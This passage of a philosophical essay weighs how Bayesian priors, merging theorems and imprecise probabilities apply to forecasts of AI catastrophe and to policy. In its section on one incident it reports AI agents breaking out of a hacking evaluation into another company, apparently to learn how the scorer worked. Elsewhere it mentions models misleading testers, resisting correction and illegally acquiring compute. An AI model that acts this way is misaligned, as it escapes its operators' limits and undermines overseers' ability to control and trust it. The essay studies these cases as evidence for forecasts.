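None of the procedures so far gives a single defensible prior for AI catastrophe, but the choice won't matter for long if evidence overrides it. Many Bayesians have said that evidence does so in science generally. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, quotes Patrick Suppes, who wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions with the clarity and sharpness of its results". Several theorems support this claim, but only under conditions that AI catastrophe may not meet.

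### What the merging theorems guarantee

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart set out its conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Two people must see the same endless stream of evidence, and it must eventually settle every question they have opinions about. Neither person may give zero probability to anything that the other thinks has some chance of happening. If these conditions hold, each person should give probability 1 to their opinions becoming arbitrarily close on every question at once.

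Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, prove a similar theorem for hypotheses stated in a formal language that includes arithmetic. The theorem requires evidence that distinguishes every possible world from every other. They note that they can't estimate how long agreement will take without further assumptions. They also note that the guarantee has probability 1 only according to the priors people start with, so it doesn't justify those priors.

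The condition about zero probabilities requires more than agreement about which observations are possible. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads half the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think that any finite run of tosses is possible, but no run will make them agree, because each has ruled out the other's hypothesis. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require people to avoid this. When a quantity can take any value in a continuous range, everyone has to give zero probability to some possibilities, and no general rule determines which ones.

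Zaffora Blando proves a version of the theorem for people whose priors a computer could calculate. They will almost surely come to agree if they start out agreeing about which endless sequences of observations count as random, which she interprets as agreeing about what overall regularities to expect in nature. So they need to agree on something before the evidence arrives, as with green and grue.

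Even when every condition holds, agreement can be slow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates a skeptic who at first expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The actual rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 63.5% and 64.7%. But their probabilities that the coin's long-run frequency of heads is above about 64% still differ by 23 percentage points. This gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to one point would take roughly 340,000 tosses. People can therefore agree about what they will see next long before they agree about what is producing it. Two forecasters might likewise expect the same things from next year's AI models but disagree about whether such models tend to resist correction.

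AI catastrophe also fails the condition that evidence keeps arriving indefinitely. If people are alive in 2101, they will know that AI did not cause human extinction by the end of 2100, but too late for that knowledge to be useful. If AI did cause extinction, nobody will be left to agree. A forecaster needs to know how much agreement to expect between people with different priors, given the evidence available before then.

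### When the priors differ by a factor of 2,000

Freitas-Groff's range runs from 1/10,000 to 1/6. The prior odds at the two ends are 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 5, which differ by a factor of about 2,000. Suppose a skeptic starts from the lower prior, a worried forecaster starts from the higher one, and they agree on every Bayes factor.

| Bayes factor of all the evidence | Skeptic | Worried forecaster | Difference in percentage points |
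|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.02% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 16.7% | 16.7 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 66.7% | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 99.5% | 90.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.0% | 99.9995% | 1.0 |

The two people's odds differ by a factor of 2,000 in every row, because both multiply their odds by the same Bayes factor. The difference between their probabilities can still grow a lot. A Bayes factor of 1,000, which is very strong evidence, leaves one of them at 9% and the other almost certain.

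They agree for practical purposes if the evidence is strong enough. A Bayes factor of about a million would take 20 independent findings, each twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. They agree more easily when the evidence points to safety, since a Bayes factor of 1/1,000 leaves both thinking that catastrophe is very unlikely. Nobody can rely on evidence to produce this agreement about AI without some reason to expect evidence that strong.

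### Evidence that fits both outcomes

The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, from February 2026, argues that such evidence won't come. The post is unreviewed, and its author says a full paper is still in progress, so its theorems call for some caution. It calls a probability *canonical* if reasonable scientific frameworks all reach nearly the same value on the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because observations of orbits lead astronomers to nearly the same number. The author thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

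One reason is that a record without disasters fits safe and catastrophic models equally well. A model on which AI never does serious harm and a model on which it kills everyone in 2080 both predict that people will survive 2027. When people do survive, the Bayes factor between these models is 1, so their relative odds stay the same.

Another reason is that people with different frameworks can read the same event in opposite ways. The post illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Yudkowsky, who replied with a parable about an asteroid. (The author doesn't claim to speak for either.) Suppose a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws. Someone with Yudkowsky's framework may conclude that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it. Someone with Bostrom's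 may see a warning that will push governments to act in time, and so lower their estimate of the risk.

Nielsen and Stewart show that shared evidence can push perfectly rational people further apart. It moves two people in opposite directions on a hypothesis exactly when their Bayes factors lie on opposite sides of 1. If the person who started with the lower probability has the Bayes factor below 1, they end up further apart. This can also happen when they start with the same probability for the hypothesis. Suppose one person gives a claim G a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%. Both think a coin is fair and has nothing to do with G. Each therefore gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis "either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails". If they then see the coin land heads, their probabilities for that hypothesis become 10% and 90%.

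The post models a long series of such events as a random walk, in which each observation widens or narrows the gap between two people's odds. If each observation doubles or halves the gap, a 2,000-fold gap is about 11 halvings from agreement. If 40% of observations widen the gap, agreement takes 55 observations on average. If 49% widen it, agreement takes 550. If 60% widen it, the two people have only about a 1% chance of ever agreeing. The post says that the time to agreement grows "superexponentially" as the share of observations that widen the gap approaches one-half. This seems to be a mistake, because the time in such a walk is inversely proportional to the difference between the shares of narrowing and widening observations.

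The author doesn't conclude that any probability is as good as another. If a framework works like a programming language, the invariance theorem limits how far a change of framework can shift the odds. Two people's overall probabilities of catastrophe also can't differ by much more than the probabilities given by the safe and dangerous models they are weighing, which were 1% and 40% in the earlier example. If a change of framework moves the odds in favor of the dangerous model from 2 to 1 down to 1 to 2, the probability of catastrophe falls from 27% to 14%. A larger shift can cover almost the whole range, as it did when the basic term changed from "pursues a goal" to "follows instructions". The limit is therefore reassuring only for frameworks that are easy to translate into each other, and nobody has measured how easily views about AI can be translated.

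### Defining a permanent loss

The author makes a separate argument about catastrophes that permanently reduce humanity's potential. No finite record can establish that a loss is permanent, since people might always recover later. To estimate the probability by simulating many futures, a forecaster needs a test that classifies each future from a limited stretch of it, and any such test will misclassify some. The author argues that a more accurate test needs information that neither data nor computation can supply, so two people may end up calculating the probabilities of different events.

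This is logically correct, but it may not matter much in practice. The proof guarantees only that a test misclassifies some future whose description isn't much longer than the test's own. If that description takes 100 bits, the universal prior gives the future a weight of around 10⁻³⁰. The forecaster can also avoid the problem, as Sienicki and Sienicki suggest, by asking whether people will lose control by the end of 2100 and still lack it in 2150. Asking about human extinction by the end of 2100 doesn't raise this problem.

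### Whether knowledge of mechanisms is strong evidence

The argument about evidence is more serious. It assumes that what we have seen of AI fits safe and catastrophic models equally well. A good reply is that people on both sides of the AI catastrophe debate argue from views about how training works, how companies compete and how governments respond to accidents, and we have a great deal of evidence about all of these.

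Such evidence can count even if every surviving theory fits it perfectly. Suppose a forecaster sorts her theories of AI into a safe family and a dangerous family. Theories with 40% of the dangerous family's weight and 10% of the safe family's weight imply that testers will catch a model misleading them by 2026. The remaining theories imply that this won't happen. Testers then catch a model doing so. The surviving theories all predicted this with certainty, so the Bayes factor between any two of them is 1. But the observation eliminated more of the safe family's weight, so the Bayes factor between the families is 0.4/0.1, or 4, in favor of the dangerous one. Comparing only the surviving theories would leave out this evidence.

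For similar reasons, the post goes too far in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors untouched. If one model gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another gives it a 0.001% chance, a thousand years without a catastrophe would favor the second by about 23,000 to 1. The only dangerous models this evidence would not count against are those in which the danger arises later, and some of these are as contrived as grue. Over ten years, however, the Bayes factor would be only 1.1, and forecasters today are much closer to this situation.

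The reply about mechanisms is also limited because the 40% and 10% in the example are themselves judgments of plausibility. A forecaster who thinks that safe AI would probably misbehave early on might use 40% for both, which would make her Bayes factor 1. So knowledge of mechanisms can be strong evidence, but its strength depends on how someone weighs the theories within each family. People who disagree about the prior for catastrophe will often disagree about these weights too.

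### One incident and two Bayes factors

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report the following month. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did its own investigation and reported that hundreds of agents had taken part and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

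A worried reader might think an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, because she expects a catastrophe to be preceded by agents that pursue a goal past the limits people set for them. She might give it a 15% chance if AI isn't heading for catastrophe. Her Bayes factor is then 4, which raises her probability of catastrophe from 1/6 to 44%.

A skeptical reader might note that the agents were in a hacking evaluation and that their containment failed. He would expect such an accident whether or not catastrophe follows. He might even think it slightly more likely in a world that stays safe, since early accidents that kill nobody give companies and governments a reason to tighten their controls. If he gives the accident a probability of 40% in a world headed for catastrophe and 60% in a world that stays safe, his Bayes factor is 2/3, and his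 odds of catastrophe fall from 1/10,000 to 1/15,000. The two readers' odds differed by a factor of 2,000 before the accident and now differ by a factor of 12,000.

I made up these percentages, but neither reader has made an obvious mistake. They could make progress by asking whether the agents would have behaved the same way on a task unrelated to hacking, and whether companies become more careful after accidents. Further evidence about AI and institutions could answer these questions.

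The forum post recommends that people with rival frameworks agree in advance on an observable event that has to come before any catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their probability of catastrophe. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources. Suppose both readers agree that this has a 50% chance of happening by 2030 if catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance otherwise. If it happens, the Bayes factor is 10, and their probabilities of catastrophe become 67% and 0.1%. If it doesn't, the Bayes factor is about 0.53, and their probabilities become 9.5% and 0.005%.

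This is good advice, because neither reader can reinterpret the event afterwards. But a few such events won't wash out the differences between priors, although the author expects this kind of agreement to do so. As long as both readers use the same Bayes factors, their odds will still differ by a factor of 2,000.

### What studies of forecasters show

People disagree widely about AI in practice, and discussion has done little to change that. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people spent about four months forecasting threats to humanity, writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another. Some were experts, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-term questions. Hadshar and the institute report the median forecasts for AI.

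| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' odds of extinction are about 8 times the superforecasters'. The experts may have expected advanced AI to arrive sooner. A survey after the tournament tested this by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The factor between their odds fell only from about 9 to about 6. This comparison is rough because few experts answered and the two questions defined extinction differently. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about what would happen after such AI arrived. For example, skeptics argued that an AI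 would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, while others replied that it might need to succeed only once.

It isn't clear which group to trust. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction. The median for the top fifth of experts at this task was 0.24%, much closer to the superforecasters' forecasts, but this group had only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better at the task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may know well.

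The institute later tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) report in *Why They Disagree* that the collaboration took months, produced little convergence, and traced the disagreement to different forecasts and models of cause and effect rather than to moral values.

Their own study reached a similar conclusion from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break guests' arguments about AI into premises, then paired optimists with pessimists to find where the arguments conflicted. In 7,526 pairs of arguments about existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other. The next table covers the conflicts that didn't depend on a deeper one, and compares them with what we would expect if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used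 it.

| Kind of premise | Share of basic conflicts | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

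These figures describe what podcast guests say, which may differ from their private reasons, and language models did the sorting. Many of the pairs had never spoken to each other, and a conversation might have resolved some of their conflicts. Still, if people disagreed mostly because they had different information, we would expect more of the conflicts to be about current facts.

The two sides could still have the same intrinsic prior. A belief about what causes what can come from years of building software or studying history, which provide evidence that the other side may lack or weigh differently. The factor of 8 between experts and superforecasters would arise if they agreed about all the evidence but started from odds that differed by 8, or if they started from the same odds but the experts treated each of three pieces of evidence as twice as strong. Both explanations give the same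 final probabilities, so we can't tell which is true without also asking both groups how strongly each piece of evidence counts.

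## Reporting and deciding when the prior gives no number

A forecaster who has tried all these procedures might reasonably decline to give a starting probability for AI catastrophe. She may still have to advise a government or decide how to vote, and what she can say depends partly on why she has no number.

### Three reasons for having no number

P may have no value for AI catastrophe. Timothy Williamson rules this out, because his P has a value for every proposition. But Keynes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, denied that practical judgment can put a number on the probability of every argument. If P has no value here, there is no right starting probability, so 1% can't be a good or poor estimate of it. The forecaster can still make comparisons that follow from logic. For example, extinction by 2050 can't be more probable than extinction by 2100.

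P might instead have a vague value, much as there is no exact height at which a man becomes tall. A prior of 1/2 might be clearly too high and one in a trillion clearly too low, with no single correct figure in between. The forecaster can then assert whatever is true for every acceptable precise value. If those values run from 1/10,000 to 1/6, she can say that catastrophe is less probable than heads on a fair coin, but not whether it is more probable than 1%.

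Or P might have an exact value that nobody can find out. Then she can be uncertain about that value as she would be about any other fact. If she gives a 90% probability to 1/10,000 and a 10% probability to 1/6, her own starting probability should be the weighted average, about 1.7%. But she would need a reason for choosing those weights, and the procedures that failed to supply a prior are unlikely to supply that reason.

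Whether a probability is vague or merely unknown can affect which choices are reasonable. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others, each blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both preferences, since it would have to be below 1/3 for the first and above 1/3 for the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Katie Steele points out that these choices make sense only if the person's beliefs are indeterminate. Someone who has a precise probability but can't tell what it is should still make choices that fit a single value.

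### Using a set of probabilities

James Joyce argues that thin evidence calls for an *imprecise probability*, which is a set of probability functions instead of one. Vallinder explains the motivation in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* with three urns of 100 marbles each. The first contains 50 black and 50 white marbles, the second contains only black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, and the third contains marbles of unknown colors. The probability of drawing black from the first urn is clearly 1/2. For the third urn, indifference again gives a different number for each way of listing the colors, and Joyce thinks any exact number goes beyond the evidence.

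We can picture the set as a committee whose members each have precise credences and condition on new evidence in the usual way. The person whose beliefs the committee represents is definitely more confident of one thing than another only if every member is. If the members' priors for AI catastrophe range from 1/10,000 to 1/6, a Bayes factor of 10 leaves their probabilities too far apart to be much use, but after a Bayes factor of 1/1,000 they would all agree that the risk is small.

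### Sets that never narrow

The limits of 1/10,000 and 1/6 came from Freitas-Groff's choice of reference classes. Someone who thinks the evidence doesn't exclude any prior would have to include every value between 0 and 1, and then no shared Bayes factor could narrow the range. The table shows the priors that three members of such a committee must start with to reach a given posterior after evidence that favors catastrophe by a million to one.

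| Prior | Posterior after a Bayes factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 99 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

We could do the same for any other posterior, so the committee still covers everything between 0 and 1. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. It also happens with a coin of unknown bias. After 500 heads and 500 tails, most of us would be confident that the coin is close to fair, but a person who began with every possible prior still couldn't say anything about the next toss. Joyce accepts this because he thinks someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the tosses should change her mind.

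Vallinder proves that excluding extreme priors isn't enough to solve this, even if every member must start with a probability of heads inside some range, such as 10% to 90%, and rule out no possible bias. Joyce mentions that requirement without endorsing it. One member might start with the equivalent of 88,000 imaginary heads and 12,000 imaginary tails. After the 1,000 real tosses, its probability of heads is 88,500/101,000, or 87.6%. More tosses would eventually move it, but there is always another member that has barely moved. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to tails, which seems to be a slip, because the member above would satisfy a limit of 9 to 1. Limiting the *number* of imaginary tosses does work. If no member may start with more than 100, they all end up between 45% and 55% after the same 1,000 tosses.

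Another idea is to remove members who gave the evidence too low a probability. But who gets removed can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Suppose the cut-off is 5%, and a member gives one finding a probability of 50%, another 10%, and both together 2%. If the 10% finding comes first, she gives the other a probability of 0.02/0.1, or 20%, and stays on the committee. If the 50% finding comes first, she gives the other 0.02/0.5, or 4%, and has to leave.

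Vallinder's main conclusion is that inertia affects nearly every proposition if a rational person's set must contain every prior that the evidence doesn't rule out. Before she has any evidence, she can rule out hardly any priors, so she would remain completely undecided about each proposition until her evidence entailed it or its negation. This is a serious objection to Joyce's reason for using sets, though not to sets in general. A forecaster can start with a narrower set, such as the range from 1/10,000 to 1/6, but she then has to defend two numbers instead of one.

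### White's coin

Roger White objects that someone whose uncertainty is represented by a set of probabilities can become less certain about a fair coin when she sees how it lands. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* discusses a version in which Mark has no idea whether some claim p is true, but Jack knows. Jack paints over a fair coin, then writes whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses it, and Mark sees it land with "p" facing up.

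Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true. A committee member who gave p a probability of 10% gave 5% to "p is true and the coin lands heads" and 45% to "p is false and the coin lands tails". These are the only ways for "p" to land facing up, so her new probability of heads is 5/50, or 10%, the same as her probability for p. If the members' probabilities for p covered everything from 0 to 1, their probabilities of heads have spread from 1/2 to that whole range, which is called *dilation*.

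One reply is that the toss is informative. If Mark had known that p was almost certainly false, he could have concluded from seeing "p" on top that the coin had almost certainly landed tails. Because he can't judge how probable p is, he can't tell what the toss shows. A forecaster is in a similar position when an inspector who may be lying tells her that a model is safe.

But White has a stronger argument. The same thing happens if the coin lands with "not p" facing up, so Mark knows before the toss that his probability of heads will spread over the whole range. According to Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, a rational person who knows what she will come to believe should believe it already. Mark should therefore be completely undecided about heads before the toss, which is absurd for a fair coin.

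Joyce answers that Mark would end up in a different state of mind in each case. The member who gave p 10% moves to 10% for heads if "p" lands facing up and to 90% if "not p" does. Topey replies that differences like this don't matter when credences are precise. Suppose Mark knows that tomorrow he will learn either that Amanda was at his party if and only if Becky was, or that Amanda was there if and only if Carl was, and that either way he will then be 50% confident that Amanda was there. He should be 50% confident now, even though he would know different things in the two cases.

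Topey is right that a difference between the two states isn't enough to answer White. But each committee member does satisfy the Reflection Principle, since the average of 10% and 90% is 50%. The principle fails when applied to the range as a whole, and a defender of sets can deny that a range must behave like a single credence. This has a practical drawback. With precise probabilities, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dilation partly undermines this result.

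### Reports that don't need an intrinsic prior

A forecaster without a prior can still report how strongly a finding favors one specific hypothesis over another, as Elliott Sober recommends in the debate about theism. She might say that testers' findings are four times as probable if capable AI systems tend to resist correction as they are if the systems don't. Her readers can then multiply their own odds by four.

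She can also report probabilities that depend on stated assumptions, such as "40% if capable systems resist correction and 1% if they don't". This shows what further research would have to find out and gives a reader who rejects the 40% a specific claim to dispute.

Another useful report is a threshold, such as "after this evidence, the probability is above 1% for anyone whose prior was above about 1 in 1,000". Readers can then check whether their own prior was above that threshold.

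Finally, she and her opponents can agree in advance on what certain warning signs would mean, as the forum post on unprecedented catastrophes recommended. They could also agree on how they would respond, although a sign that persuades one of them to act may not persuade another.

### When the disagreement affects a decision

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would do 200 units of damage, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 1/200, or 0.5%. The table gives the precaution's expected gain, after subtracting its cost, for a skeptic who puts that probability at 1/10,000 and a worried forecaster who puts it at 1/6.

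| Loss averted | Worth paying for above | Skeptic's expected gain | Worried forecaster's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 200 | 0.5% | −0.98 | 32 |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 1 | 3,332 |

The skeptic and the worried forecaster both reject the precaution if the loss is 5 and both approve it if the loss is 20,000, so in those cases they don't need to settle their dispute about the prior. The dispute matters only when the break-even probability lies between their two estimates. For a loss of 200, the skeptic would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 50 before approving, and the worried forecaster would keep approving unless she got evidence with a Bayes factor below about 1/40.

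The result also depends on how well the precaution works. If it had only a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, a loss of 20,000 would count as 200, and the two would disagree again.

What the forecaster should do also depends on why the prior gives no number. If the prior has an exact but unknown value, she averages over what it might be. She should then pay to avert a loss of 200 even if she thinks the value is only about 3% likely to be 1/6 and is otherwise 1/10,000. If the prior is vague, she has no unknown value to average over, and her committee is split.

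Adam Elga argues that no good rule tells a person with a split committee how to act. Suppose she is offered two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a profit of 5, but her committee is split on each bet, so it seems she may refuse both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga hasn't shown that every rule for sets of probabilities allows refusing both, and Elga has since acknowledged that one kind of rule forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this kind of rule gives odd results in other problems. Seamus Bradley defends imprecise probabilities but reached largely negative conclusions about climate decisions, because choosing under such severe uncertainty is difficult whatever rule one uses.

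### Whether governments should use these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI. Besides the lack of a reference class, they give a political reason. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and in a liberal democracy that explanation should not rely on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden companies and researchers who may see no reason to accept a forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk.

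They also argue that a forecaster's record can't justify trusting her about very rare events. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. So someone who turns every one-in-a-million risk into 1% could have an excellent record.

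Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replies in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high.

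The reader's point seems right. Requiring a policy to do some good even when the risk is negligible is also stricter than requiring the skeptic and the worried forecaster to agree on it. They both wanted to spend 1 unit to avert a loss of 20,000, but that precaution would fail the stricter test if it had no other benefits. The argument about legitimacy is more convincing for policies that restrict people's freedom than for cheap ones, such as paying for research.

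Others say that declining to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because a government must either take the precaution or not. If it refuses to spend 1 unit to avert a loss of 200, it acts as if it thought the probability was below 0.5%. That describes how the government acts, but it doesn't show what the government believes. Suppose the cost falls from 1 to 0.99. A government that put the probability at exactly 0.5% would have been indifferent before and would now pay, but an undecided government might well stay undecided. So being undecided isn't the same as having a probability of 0.5%. An undecided government is still responsible for what happens if it doesn't act, and it should be able to explain its choice.

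Another commenter points out that a policy decision requires an estimate of what the policy would change. If we were sure to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection program. With AI, "no precautions" is hard even to define, since companies already try to make their products controllable. A forecaster who quotes 5% should therefore say which precautions she assumes.

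### Cluelessness about the effects of acting

The decision table was built on the assumption that the precaution has no effects besides its cost and the loss it averts. DiGiovanni (2025), in *1. The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, questions this assumption for people who want to do good from an *impartial* perspective, which gives moral weight to all consequences, however distant. He suggests that even efforts to reduce existential risk may be neither good, bad nor neutral on balance, because we are unaware of many possible consequences and these may matter more than the ones we can foresee. He concludes that the expected value of such efforts is not a single number. In *Cluelessness* (June 2026), DiGiovanni restated this "unawareness argument" and invited direct criticism of it.

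Suppose that the precaution's unforeseen effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000 units on average. For a loss of 20,000, the worried forecaster's expected gain is then between 2,332 and 4,332, so she still approves. The skeptic's is between −999 and 1,001, so he can no longer tell whether the precaution is worthwhile. Even someone who knew the prior exactly could have the same doubt.

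The reply that unforeseen good and bad effects cancel out, leaving an average of zero, relies on the principle of indifference again. Having no idea which way the effects go doesn't show that they balance. Similarly, a commenter on *I can’t conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns ‘cancel out’* is "clueless" about whether reducing existential risk is good, and explains that this means having a credence too indeterminate to use in calculating an expected value, not a credence of 50%.

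A better reply is that the range may not be that wide. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for instance, doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for prioritizing the far future. The range of −1,000 to 1,000 was invented, and the argument needs a reason to think the real range is wide enough to include both good and bad overall results.

The argument is also less of a problem for people with narrower aims. A government that mainly wants to protect its own citizens over the next century can set aside effects in the distant future, and it knows more about the effects that remain. If the remaining effects were worth between −0.5 and 0.5 units, the skeptic's expected gain would be between 0.5 and 1.5, and he would again approve the precaution.
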